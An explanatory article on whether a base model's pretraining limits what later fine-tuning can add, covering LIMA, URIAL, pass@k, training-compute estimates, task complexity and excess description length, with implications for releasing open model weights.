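# Whether a base model's pretraining caps what later fine-tuning can add

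## Pretraining, fine-tuning and the question of a ceiling

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and developers build it in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses most of the data and computing power and produces a base model. Fine-tuning is any later training that starts from the base model's weights (the billions of numbers set during pretraining), whatever its method or size. Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning can add. Pretraining may set a ceiling, which is the highest level of performance on a task that anyone could reach from that base model with a given budget of computing power, data and outside help. Alternatively, later training may be able to supply whatever the base model lacked, as long as someone has the means to provide it. The disagreement matters to developers who publish a model's weights, because other people can keep training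 the model after its release.

### From raw text to a finished model

A language model works on tokens, which are chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step, so a completion grows one token at a time (Lambert, 2026, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*). During pretraining, the model predicts each next token in real text, which nobody has to label. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Grammar, facts, arithmetic and programming all help with the prediction, so the model learns some of each.

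*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of how much data each stage of training used. Olmo 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 or 32 billion parameters (weights). Its pretraining mix holds 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. "Midtraining" then added 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it mathematics and code, and a third stage added 50 or 100 billion tokens that included many long documents. The team counts all three stages as pretraining when it reports how long the work took, and calls the resulting model "base". But the midtraining mix included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later training. The border between pretraining and fine-tuning is therefore partly a matter of convention, which complicates any claim that a skill came from one or the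 other.

A base model is awkward to use. It may well respond to a question with five more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) addresses this by training the model on example inputs paired with the outputs it should give. Olmo 3's reasoning version was trained on about 2.25 million such examples. Other models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers, so this stage was also distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, its teacher. A PyTorch primer compares SFT to learning chess from Magnus Carlsen's games, where the learner can get as good as Carlsen but no better. That limit comes from the teacher, and the comparison leaves open whether the model's pretraining sets a lower one.

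Olmo 3 next learned from 200,000 pairs of answers to favour the better one in each pair. It then went through reinforcement learning (RL) on about 105,000 prompts. In RL the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. The program checks mathematics against a reference answer and code by running tests. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, so this stage involved far more text than the number of prompts suggests. But the model wrote that text itself, and received only the prompts and a score for each answer from outside.

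Continued pretraining returns to plain next-token prediction, usually on text from one domain, and can involve a large amount of data. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) trained their Codex models this way on 100 billion tokens. Developers combine these methods freely. According to the newsletter Interconnects, GLM-5, a February 2026 model, went through SFT and then three rounds of RL (for reasoning, for acting as an agent and for general use), with distillation across the rounds.

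### Surfacing or teaching

On the surfacing view, fine-tuning mostly makes a model reliably show what it already learned in pretraining, which is usually called elicitation. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls this the dominant perspective on SFT. The view's best-known form is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that later training mainly sets style and format. The gains can still be large on this view. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares post-training to Formula 1, where most teams start the year with a new chassis and engine, spend the rest of it on aerodynamics and other systems, and can end up with a dramatically faster car.

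The proportions of training data count in favour of this view. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put Olmo 3 7B's main pretraining run at 5.93 trillion tokens and everything after the base model at 45 billion, which is less than 1% of that. For SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, they give 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, 3.2 trillion of midtraining and 37.5 billion afterwards. It would be odd if a model learned its mathematics from so small a share of its training text. But quantity is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single page can contain a fact that appears nowhere in six trillion tokens.

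On the teaching view, fine-tuning can give a model capabilities it lacked. Fine-tuning adjusts the same weights as pretraining, by the same kind of small correction, and nothing in the procedure marks the point at which pretraining stopped. If the new material contains enough of something the base model lacked, the model should learn it much as it learned everything else. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that "imitation" sounds weaker than it is, because what the model learns depends on what it imitates. The examples may come from a stronger model, from a long search, or from work done with tools.

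Test scores before and after fine-tuning can't show whether it added an ability or brought out one the model already had. Suppose two people each get 5 out of 100 on a French test. One grew up in a French-speaking home but hasn't used the language for thirty years, and she froze and misread half the instructions. The other has never studied French. Both take a course and then score 60, although the course only reminded her of what she knew, while he learned the language from scratch. To tell the cases apart, we would have to ask how many lessons each needed, or whether either can now do things the course never covered, such as follow a nursery rhyme.

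Language models pose the same difficulty. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that a latent capability and an absent one can start from the same score, and that accuracy can rise with more data in either case. Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL doesn't help either. Li and Liu argue that both methods can produce copying or discovery, although people tend to associate SFT with copying and RL with discovery.

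Their argument has a piece of mathematics in it that is worth following. Many forms of RL reward good answers and also penalise the model for drifting away from where it started. Write p₀(y) for the starting probability of an answer y, R(y) for its reward and β for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of such training is then a new probability q(y) proportional to

p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β).

Training of this kind multiplies the starting model's odds of giving a correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1, every other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1, the multiplier is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A correct answer that the starting model gave once in a thousand tries comes up about 96% of the time after training. One that it gave once in a billion tries comes up about once in 45,000, too rarely for an ordinary user to see. The first case would produce a very large benchmark gain, all of it from eliciting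 answers the starting model could already give.

A language model gives nearly every string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it could always have produced the answer. Li and Liu therefore draw the line at what a model can practically produce within finite budgets, which they call its accessible support. Some behaviours are common from the start, some are rare but appear under repeated sampling, and some require a series of improbable steps that sampling seldom completes. Li and Liu use the term "creation" only when training brings a behaviour into the accessible support for the first time.

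However, the formula describes an ideal, and practice has moved away from it. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the drift penalty for Olmo 3, and describe doing so as common. Without the penalty, the base model still limits RL, but less strictly, because RL can reward only the answers that the model happens to write. Small steps might also add up. Once training has made one rare move routine, the model can start to write answers that build on it, and training can then reinforce those too. Experiments are needed to show how far this goes in practice, since the formula covers only the first step.

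### Why released weights raise the stakes

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct mistakes by withdrawing the model, adding a filter, or closing the account of someone who misuses it. It can do none of this to copies that others run from published weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, stresses that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning. Filters that run alongside the model are even easier to remove, since whoever runs the model can leave them out. Open-weight models are also capable; the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) put them less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

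The safety tests that inform a developer's decision to publish a model's weights are run on the model as it is before release. The developer can repeat them later but can't take the weights back. It therefore has to use the original results to judge every version that other people will make from those weights, and a known ceiling on what fine-tuning can add would be valuable. Suppose a developer has decided that no freely available model should score above 60 on a test of some dangerous skill, and its base model scores 35. If the developer knew that fine-tuning within any budget an outsider could plausibly have adds at most 15 points, it could publish the weights with a margin of 10 points. If it has no idea how much fine-tuning adds, the score of 35 is little help in deciding whether release is safe.

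The surfacing and teaching views lead to different worries. If fine-tuning only surfaces capabilities, the developer has a fair chance of finding the limit before release by training the model as hard as it can and seeing where the score stops rising. But as *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* notes, a latent capability may need very little data and computing power to bring out, and people with few resources may manage it. If fine-tuning teaches new capabilities, it probably takes more data and computing power, but the limit depends on things outside the model, such as the quality of the available teachers and datasets. Those improve every year, even though the model's weights stay the same, so a margin that looked ample at release could shrink even if the original test was sound.

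### Two formulas

Much of the evidence on ceilings turns on the difference between what a model usually does and what it can do if one lets it try many times. The standard measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. One could draw k answers and see, but the outcome would jump about from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n, count the c correct answers among them, and work out what share of all possible selections of k answers would contain at least one of the c:

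pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The fraction is the share of selections that contain no correct answer, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share that contain at least one. The benchmark score is the average of this value over all its problems.

If 2 of 100 samples for a problem are correct, the fraction for k = 1 is 98/100, so pass@1 is 2%. For k = 50, most of the terms cancel and leave (50 × 49)/(100 × 99), or about 0.25, so pass@50 is about 75%. Treating the 2% as the true success rate and computing 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ gives only 64%. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average.

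A model with these figures is nearly useless to someone who wants a single answer, but rather good for someone who can sample fifty answers and check them automatically. The checker matters because pass@k assumes that something can pick out the correct answer. The measure is also useful in the dispute over elicitation. If fine-tuning lifts pass@1 on this problem from 2% to 75%, the trained model does in one attempt what the base model already did in fifty. *The Flexibility Trap* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a base model's pass@k as a stand-in for what RL could get out of it, since RL has nothing to reward when no sample is ever correct, though this inference is disputed.

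The budget in the definition of a ceiling needs a unit too. The usual estimate of the computing power that a training run takes, counted in elementary arithmetic operations, is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and working out the correction costs about twice as much again, which gives six. "Active" matters for models that use only some of their parameters on any one token. Olmo 3 uses all of them, so the main pretraining run of its 7-billion-parameter version comes to 6 × 7 billion × 5.93 trillion, or about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. The same rule puts 45 billion tokens of fine-tuning at about 1.9 × 10²¹, and dividing such a figure by the first gives the compute ratio, on which some attempts at regulation rely. For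 RL the rule counts too little, because it leaves out the cost of writing the answers. In the RL runs for Olmo 3's reasoning models, Ettinger and colleagues used about five times as much GPU capacity on writing answers as on updating the weights.

In most of the cases that follow, researchers changed one factor, such as the number of examples, the teacher, the reward or the pretraining text, and measured how well a base model could then perform. The other cases are released models whose later training is at least partly documented, and a legal rule under which the compute ratio determines when a modified model counts as a new one.

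## LIMA: a thousand examples and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The superficial alignment hypothesis dates from May 2023. At that time, developers usually turned a base model into an assistant by training it on tens of thousands to millions of example answers, often followed by RL on human ratings. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) used a thousand examples and no RL in *LIMA*. Their model did well enough for them to claim that pretraining supplies nearly everything a language model knows and can do. If they were right, fine-tuning can add little, and the base model largely determines how capable the assistant can be.

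### A thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, on 1,000 examples. Of these, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums, 200 from wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction. The researchers wrote 200 more themselves and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. A Stack Exchange answer had to be the top answer to its question, with a score of at least 10 and a length between 1,200 and 4,096 characters, and they excluded any that used the first person or mentioned other answers. The prompts covered many subjects, but the answers all read like the work of one helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens, and the model went through it several times.

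The team gave 300 new prompts to LIMA and five other models and asked crowd workers to compare the answers in pairs. The workers rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases. The figure was 46% against Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RL on human feedback. These percentages include ties, so the workers preferred the answer from GPT-4, the leading model at the time, in 57% of cases. LIMA also did better than a version of LLaMA 65B that the team had fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset with 52 times as many examples.

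Zhou and colleagues proposed that a model picks up what it knows and can do "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then teaches it which of the many formats it has seen to use when it talks to people. By alignment they meant the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant. On this view, the model learns to follow a question with a clear answer instead of, say, more questions. They added that if alignment is mostly about style, "a rather small set of examples" should be enough to tune a model.

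Smaller experiments supported the same conclusion. Training a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness, whereas filtering the examples for quality raised them by half a point on a six-point scale. An experiment with conversations provided stronger evidence. The thousand examples contained no dialogues, and in 6 out of 10 test conversations LIMA stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Adding 30 dialogues to the training set raised the share of excellent replies from 45% to 76% and cut the failures from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. It is hard to believe that a model could learn to converse from nothing in 30 examples, so it must have picked up most of the skill during pretraining.

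### The same behaviour from a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a well-written prompt should be able to select it too. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, tried this with URIAL, which puts a prompt of about 1,000 tokens before the user's question without changing the model's weights. The prompt describes a helpful, honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers in the well-organised, polite style of ChatGPT. The base model then answers the user's question by continuing the pattern.

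GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to 1,000 prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. The base model Llama-2-70b averaged 3.33 with a bare template and 4.74 with URIAL, slightly above the 4.67 average of the version Meta had tuned with SFT and RL. Mistral-7b with URIAL also beat its official tuned version, 4.63 to 4.44. The weaker Llama-2-7b with URIAL scored below its tuned version, 4.33 to 4.47. Lin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning matters less for alignment when the base model is strong.

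They also compared base and tuned models one token at a time. After the tuned model wrote an answer, they showed the base model the question and the answer up to each position, and checked how it ranked the token that the tuned model had chosen next. On average, that token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The rest were mostly stylistic or cautious words, such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", while the models tended to agree on names and facts. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a similar later experiment with Llama-3-70B, in which a few stylistic tokens, such as "Sure", were enough to narrow the base model's likely continuations to a range typical of tuned models.

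The token comparison makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model is given the text the tuned model has already written, so it never has to produce that text itself. Much of any sentence is also predictable from its first half, so even two unrelated models would agree on many tokens. In a 300-token reply, 7.8% is still about 23 places where the base model would probably have written something else. If those are polite phrases, little of substance changes, but one wrong choice of method can ruin the rest of a mathematical solution.

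### Preferred answers and correct answers

The main results for both LIMA and URIAL are based on which answers people liked, or on grades from models standing in for people. They don't directly measure what a model can get right, which is what a ceiling on capability would limit. Lin and colleagues noted that the open models, with or without URIAL, were weak at mathematics, coding and science questions, and thought that fine-tuning might still be necessary for mathematics and coding.

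Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed that a judge can strongly prefer the answers of a model that is less often correct. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B once on the LIMA dataset and once on 1,000 worked problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics version solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using the judging prompt from LIMA, it chose the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time and the mathematics version's 0.24% of the time.

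On a second task, which required the models to combine facts, the judge's preferences did follow accuracy, so the method doesn't always fail. Human judges might also have checked the arithmetic. But LIMA's test prompts were open-ended, and a response to a request for parenting advice or a comedy sketch often contains nothing to check. The 43% against GPT-4 is good evidence of how an assistant comes across but weak evidence of what it can solve. The GSM8K comparison does support the surfacing view in one respect, because only a thousand examples of the right kind produced three times the LIMA version's score.

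### More examples, higher scores

Raghavendra and colleagues then varied the number of examples, from none up to 10,000 or until the dataset ran out, for models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families. The tasks were school mathematics, coding, following instructions, and "multi-hop" questions, which need one fact to find the next. The score P rose roughly as a power of the number of examples D:

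P ∝ D^(1/b)

Here b is a constant fitted to each model and task. If b were 4, each tenfold increase in data would multiply the score by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8. A model that scored 20% after 100 examples would score about 36% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. The next tenfold increase would take it to 112%, so any such curve has to flatten eventually. The fit therefore describes the range the researchers tested, and we can't use it to find the ceiling.

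Pretraining still mattered a great deal. Scores also depended on fine-tuning, but the curves for different base models never crossed, so a model that started ahead kept its lead. Larger models also gained more from added data.

The researchers had GPT-4o sort wrong answers by type of mistake to see what was improving. The models had largely learned the required format after 100 examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict, but reasoning errors kept falling as the data grew. The total number of mistakes in mathematics tracked reasoning errors (r² of 0.98) more closely than formatting errors (0.93). That difference means little with only four training set sizes, but the continuing fall in reasoning errors shows that fine-tuning was doing more than teaching the format.

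The fall in reasoning errors could still be elicitation in Li and Liu's sense, since practice can make a half-reliable skill reliable.

### Facts from after pretraining

New facts allow a cleaner test, because a model can't surface an event that had not happened when its pretraining text was collected. Raghavendra and colleagues gathered 100 news events from after March 2023, which they give as the knowledge cutoff of Llama-3-8B, and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact directly: which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify? (Miley Cyrus.) The other added a step: who is that artist's father? (Billy Ray Cyrus.)

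They tested the base model and a version they had already fine-tuned on multi-hop questions about older facts. They then introduced the events either by fine-tuning each model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response, or by putting the relevant event in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| | Base model, direct | Base model, multi-hop | Reasoning-tuned model, direct | Reasoning-tuned model, multi-hop |
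|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new facts | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After fine-tuning on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after fine-tuning are weak evidence, since the models had trained on those questions. The multi-hop scores are better evidence, because the base model had never seen these questions and its score still rose from 12% to 37% after it trained on the events. Fine-tuning had taught it facts that pretraining could not have supplied, and it could use them, at least sometimes, to answer other questions. So it is false that all knowledge comes from pretraining, although the original claim was about "almost" all knowledge, which is compatible with fine-tuning adding a hundred facts.

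Raghavendra and colleagues go further and conclude that training on reasoning makes a model better at absorbing new knowledge. Their results only partly support this. On multi-hop questions, the reasoning-tuned model led by 15 points before either model had seen the new facts and by 18 points after both had trained on them, which is hardly a change on a test of 100 questions. When the prompt included the relevant event, the lead grew to 37 points. Training on reasoning seems to have helped the model use a fact in its prompt more than store one in its weights.

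Storing facts this way was also unreliable. When the team trained the base model on the events as plain text, a small-scale form of continued pretraining, the model scored only 16% on the multi-hop questions. Many wrong answers began with an invented version of the event. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* cites research in which forcing new knowledge into a model through SFT made it hallucinate more.

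### The defenders' reply

Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer that these critics tested one reading of a vague claim. Raghavendra and colleagues took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best possible score, then showed that scores kept rising. LIMA never defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so Vergara-Browne and colleagues restate the hypothesis as the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a pretrained model needs only a little added information to reach a fairly high score. They measure the information by the length of a computer program, a quantity they call task complexity. Reaching an excellent score may take far more information, which would not count against the hypothesis.

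They have a point about the wording. LIMA said that a small set of examples could "sufficiently tune" a model, not that it would produce the best possible results. But the critics' idea of a plateau has a basis in the paper, which reported that 16 times more data brought no improvement.

The restated hypothesis is also much weaker than the original. Zhou and colleagues made a claim about where capabilities come from, while the new version is about how little information is needed to adapt a model to reach a given score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to decide how little information, or how high a score, makes an adaptation superficial. The new version keeps the best-supported part of the original, that a small amount of fine-tuning can achieve a lot on a strong base model. It no longer covers how much a large amount of fine-tuning can achieve, which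 a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know.

One can also reject the hypothesis and keep the idea of elicitation. Interconnects calls the hypothesis wrong because fine-tuning changes much more than style. For example, RL on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, and its scores then rise on a range of reasoning tests. Yet the same post describes these behaviours as latent in the pretraining data. It also concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that it is often safer to assume the model met it in pretraining. That is a sensible working rule for someone building models, but it isn't evidence that pretraining sets a ceiling, because it assumes that the skills came from pretraining, which is the point in dispute.

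### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended the surfacing view from chat to reasoning. LIMO and s1 applied LIMA's approach to mathematics, using small sets of worked solutions. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) applies the view to models that reason at length before answering. In the experiment, a base model writes the text while the researchers add signals to its internal activity that push it towards particular kinds of reasoning step. A classifier derived from the reasoning model determines when to apply each signal. The argument is that if this hybrid performs as well as the reasoning model, the base model could already carry out the steps and lacked only the ability to tell when to use them. But the researchers fitted the signals to the reasoning model's output, so the signals may have brought in some of that model's skill.

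Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, ran SFT with millions of examples on models that started from random weights. If fine-tuning only unlocks what pretraining put there, such models should fail at hard reasoning problems however much fine-tuning they get. Some were trained on about 3.2 million mathematics answers and others on 2.6 million programming answers. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 43% on AIME-24, a demanding mathematics competition, and one with 14 billion reached 51% on a set of competitive programming problems. Pretrained models given the same fine-tuning scored 8 to 20 points higher. A short pretraining run, with less than 0.1% of the original computing power, closed up to 84% of that gap.

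A model with random weights has no pretrained knowledge to surface, so these models must have learned everything they could do from fine-tuning. They learned it from millions of examples that closely resembled the tests, and they probably could not do much else. Even so, the result implies that a released model's pretraining does not cap fine-tuning below these scores on these benchmarks, because anyone with the same data and enough computing power could replace the model's weights with random ones and get the same scores. Fine-tuning on this scale is also no longer unusual. According to Hassid and colleagues, current developers use up to hundreds of billions of tokens after pretraining, about as many as GPT-3's entire pretraining used, while LIMA used 750,000.

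Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, looked for the effects of fine-tuning inside the models. He asked six base models and their tuned versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. He also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes distinguished the texts well, but the models' own answers did not, and fine-tuning on average made the answers worse. On questions about whether a negated statement was true, however, fine-tuning repaired the poor answers of several base models. Fine-tuning largely preserved what the models represented about a text, which fits the superficial alignment hypothesis. But it greatly changed how they turned that information into an answer, including in layers well below the final ones. A base model can therefore score poorly despite having information that a modest amount of training would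 bring out. In one experiment, training on 2,000 labelled news texts improved the answers on newspaper and textbook material but inverted the model's judgments of chat messages.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether RL teaches new abilities or amplifies existing ones depends on whether the base model can carry out the separate steps of a task, and on whether it ever produces a complete solution when sampled a realistic number of times. In experiments with three small language models on artificial tasks, some models could do every step reliably but failed to improve under RL, because they never combined the steps and so never received a reward. After a modest amount of training on examples of how to combine the steps, RL produced large gains. The most that RL can achieve on its own may therefore be a poor guide to what the same base model could do if it were first trained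 on a few worked examples.

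## Defining and measuring a ceiling: experiments on Olmo 3 and SmolLM3

With unlimited computing power and data, pretraining would set no ceiling. Anyone who has a model's weights can keep training until little of the original remains, or replace the weights with random numbers and start again. If the model is too small for the task, they can add layers. So they could build anything from a released model that they could build from scratch. Vergara-Browne and colleagues prove a formal version of this. Having a model's weights can make a task easier but can't make it harder, because a program that solves the task without the weights can take them as an extra input and leave them unused.

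A model's size limits how much it can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, found that language models hold about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, or about 1.75 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters. But pretraining doesn't seem to use up this space permanently. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports that fine-tuning all of a pretrained model's weights stored 3.95 bits of new material per parameter, slightly more than the 3.6 bits that earlier researchers measured in models trained from scratch. The new material may well have displaced some of what the model learned in pretraining.

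A ceiling therefore exists only relative to a budget, and changing the budget can change the answer completely. Vergara-Browne and colleagues gave Olmo 3 7B random weights and fine-tuned it on up to 395,000 worked examples, but it never solved more than 1.1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Hassid and colleagues trained a model of about the same size, also from random weights, on 3.2 million answers, and it reached 43% on a much harder competition.

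Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how far a task lies beyond a base model. Some are based on what the model already produces when sampled many times. Others are based on how many bits of information must be added before the model performs well. A third group is based on the resources needed to reach a target score, such as the number of examples or trained parameters.

### Reach

Li and Liu's accessible support, meaning what a model can practically produce, is a definition by reach. It comes with an analogy from physics. A physical system tends towards states of low energy, while heat keeps it spread over many states. Li and Liu treat a good answer as a low-energy state, and the pull of the base model's old habits as the counterpart of heat. Training then minimises a "free energy":

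F(q) = average energy of the answers under q + β × KL(q, p₀)

Here p₀ gives the base model's probabilities, q gives the trained model's, and KL measures how far apart they are. If the energy of an answer is the negative of its reward, the solution is the RL formula given earlier.

The analogy lets Li and Liu treat SFT in the same way. They ask what energy each answer y would need for the solution to match the training examples, and get

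E(y) = −β × log(p_demo(y) / p₀(y))

where p_demo(y) is the answer's probability among the examples. Answers that are more common in the examples than in the base model's output have low energy. But if the examples contain something to which the base model gives almost no probability, the fraction grows without limit and the formula breaks down. Li and Liu take this breakdown as the border between eliciting a capability and creating one.

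The RL formula also shows how a skill can seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a wrong answer is initially 5,000 times as likely as the right one, and the right one receives a reward 1 higher. With β at 0.15, the wrong answer is still about six times as likely after training. With β at 0.1, the right answer is more than four times as likely as the wrong one. This modest change in β turns a model that usually fails into one that usually succeeds, although both could already produce the right answer.

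Li and Liu describe accessible support as a diagnostic concept with no unique way to estimate it. It depends on how one samples, how one checks the answers and how much computing power one uses. The border in the formula is also unclear in practice, because almost no answer has a probability of exactly zero. Most researchers who want a number use pass@k, but they disagree about what it shows.

### Task complexity

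Vergara-Browne and colleagues offer a definition by information that does yield numbers. They describe a task T by its possible inputs, how often each occurs, and a rule for scoring outputs. A program's score is the average it earns over those inputs. For a model with weights θ and a target score δ, the task complexity is

C(T_δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ when given θ

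They call a model (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if this length is at most b. For example, if a 5,000-bit program gets a model to 70% on GSM8K, the model is (5,000, 70%)-adaptable to that task. Leaving out θ gives C(T_δ), the length of the shortest program that reaches δ without using the model. The difference between the two lengths is how much information the model contains about doing the task at that level.

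No procedure can find the shortest program for every task, so the researchers searched for short ones in three ways. Some programs contain a prompt, usually a few worked examples, and put it before each question. Others contain training examples, fine-tune the model on them and then let it answer. The rest contain a trained adapter, a set of extra weights that the program attaches to the unchanged model. Most of the adapters use LoRA, which adds small matrices to a model's layers.

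The model itself compresses any text that a program contains. A token takes 1 bit to store if the model gives it a probability of one half, and about 10 bits if the probability is one in a thousand. The programs run in Python, whose libraries don't count towards the length. Prompts gave the best scores among the shortest programs, training examples did best at medium lengths, and the longest programs on the curve always used adapters.

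The team applied this to Olmo 3 7B, Olmo 3 32B and SmolLM3, using the version of each model from after its main pretraining run and before midtraining. Given only a minimal template, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%. A program of that length probably used a prompt, in which case the Python script took up 3,704 bits and the prompt took up the other 654, or about 82 bytes. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

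School arithmetic and the English needed to read the questions can't fit into 545 bytes, so Olmo 3 32B must have learned both in pretraining. This is a very clear case of elicitation. It also shows that a raw base-model score can greatly understate what a model can do. A developer who tested only with the minimal template would have missed more than 40 points that the right few lines of text could recover.

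Higher scores required longer programs. A program of about 151 kilobytes brought Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%, and much larger programs barely improved on that. On a test of following checkable rules, such as writing only in lower case, the models needed programs of about 1.25 megabytes to reach their best scores.

SmolLM3's GSM8K score rose much more slowly as program size increased, levelling off at 58.4% only when programs reached about 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. Storing all 3 billion of the model's parameters at 16 bits each takes roughly that much space, so the program apparently contained a complete new set of weights. On its face, this suggests that fine-tuning had to teach SmolLM3 an enormous amount.

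But each of these lengths is only an upper bound, because a shorter program that works may exist. For SmolLM3, one almost certainly does. Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the GSM8K training data at about 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored this data and repeated the same fine-tuning should produce the same weights, and it would be more than a thousand times shorter than the one found.

The bounds can show that a capability is within easy reach but not that it is far away, which also limits their use for anyone deciding whether to release a model. To establish a ceiling, a developer would have to prove that no program below a certain length reaches the score in question, and the method can't prove this.

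### After post-training

Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated the search on the post-trained models. SmolLM3's best GSM8K score rose from 58.4% to 82.8%, and its best score for following rules rose from 49.6% to 70.5%. The post-trained models also needed only short programs to get close to their best scores. As a base model, Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 × 10⁶ bits to reach its best GSM8K score, but after post-training, programs longer than about 10⁴ bits made little difference. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training shortens the program needed to reach it.

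This result fits the surfacing view, but two features of the experiment weaken it as evidence. The post-training data for both models included GSM8K training material, as the researchers point out, so the finished models had already practised this kind of question. The comparison also does not account for midtraining, in which SmolLM3 saw far more text than in post-training. Some, perhaps most, of the 24-point gain in mathematics may have come from that stage.

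A larger training effort that started from the same weights scored well above 58.4%, so that plateau was not a ceiling, whichever stage produced the gain. It was the best result one team got with one dataset and a handful of settings.

### Excess description length

Task complexity is the fewest bits needed to reach a given score. A related measure, excess description length (EDL), is the amount of useful information that a particular training run put into a model. Donoway and colleagues, in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a list of questions with answers, and Bob has only the questions. She sends him the answers one by one, in a code that uses shorter messages for answers to which the model gives higher probability. An answer with probability p takes −log₂(p) bits,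 so one with a probability of 1/16 takes 4 bits. After each answer, they both train their copies on it, so the next answer usually takes fewer bits to send.

The total that Alice sends is the minimum description length, or MDL. Not all of it improves the model, because even a well-trained model can't predict every answer perfectly. The test loss is the average number of bits that a new answer still costs once training is over. Subtracting that cost for n examples leaves the information that the model absorbed and can use on new questions:

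EDL = MDL − n × test loss

Two imaginary models illustrate how this separates elicitation from teaching. Both start by giving the right answer a probability of 1/16. In the first model the skill is latent, and a single example is enough to show it what the task calls for. Its first answer takes 4 bits, and each later one takes 1. The second model lacks the skill. Its first eight answers take 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 bits, and each later one also takes 1.

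| | Latent skill, 4 examples | Absent skill, 4 examples | Latent skill, 8 examples | Absent skill, 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDL (bits) | 7 | 15 | 11 | 23 |
| Test loss afterwards | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| EDL (bits) | 7 − 4 × 1 = 3 | 15 − 4 × 3 = 3 | 11 − 8 × 1 = 3 | 23 − 8 × 1 = 15 |
| EDL per example | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 1.875 |

After four examples, the EDL is 3 bits for both models, so that measurement alone would not distinguish them. After eight examples, they predict equally well, but the model that lacked the skill has absorbed five times as much information. Between four and eight examples, the EDL per example halves for the model with the latent skill and more than doubles for the model that lacked it.

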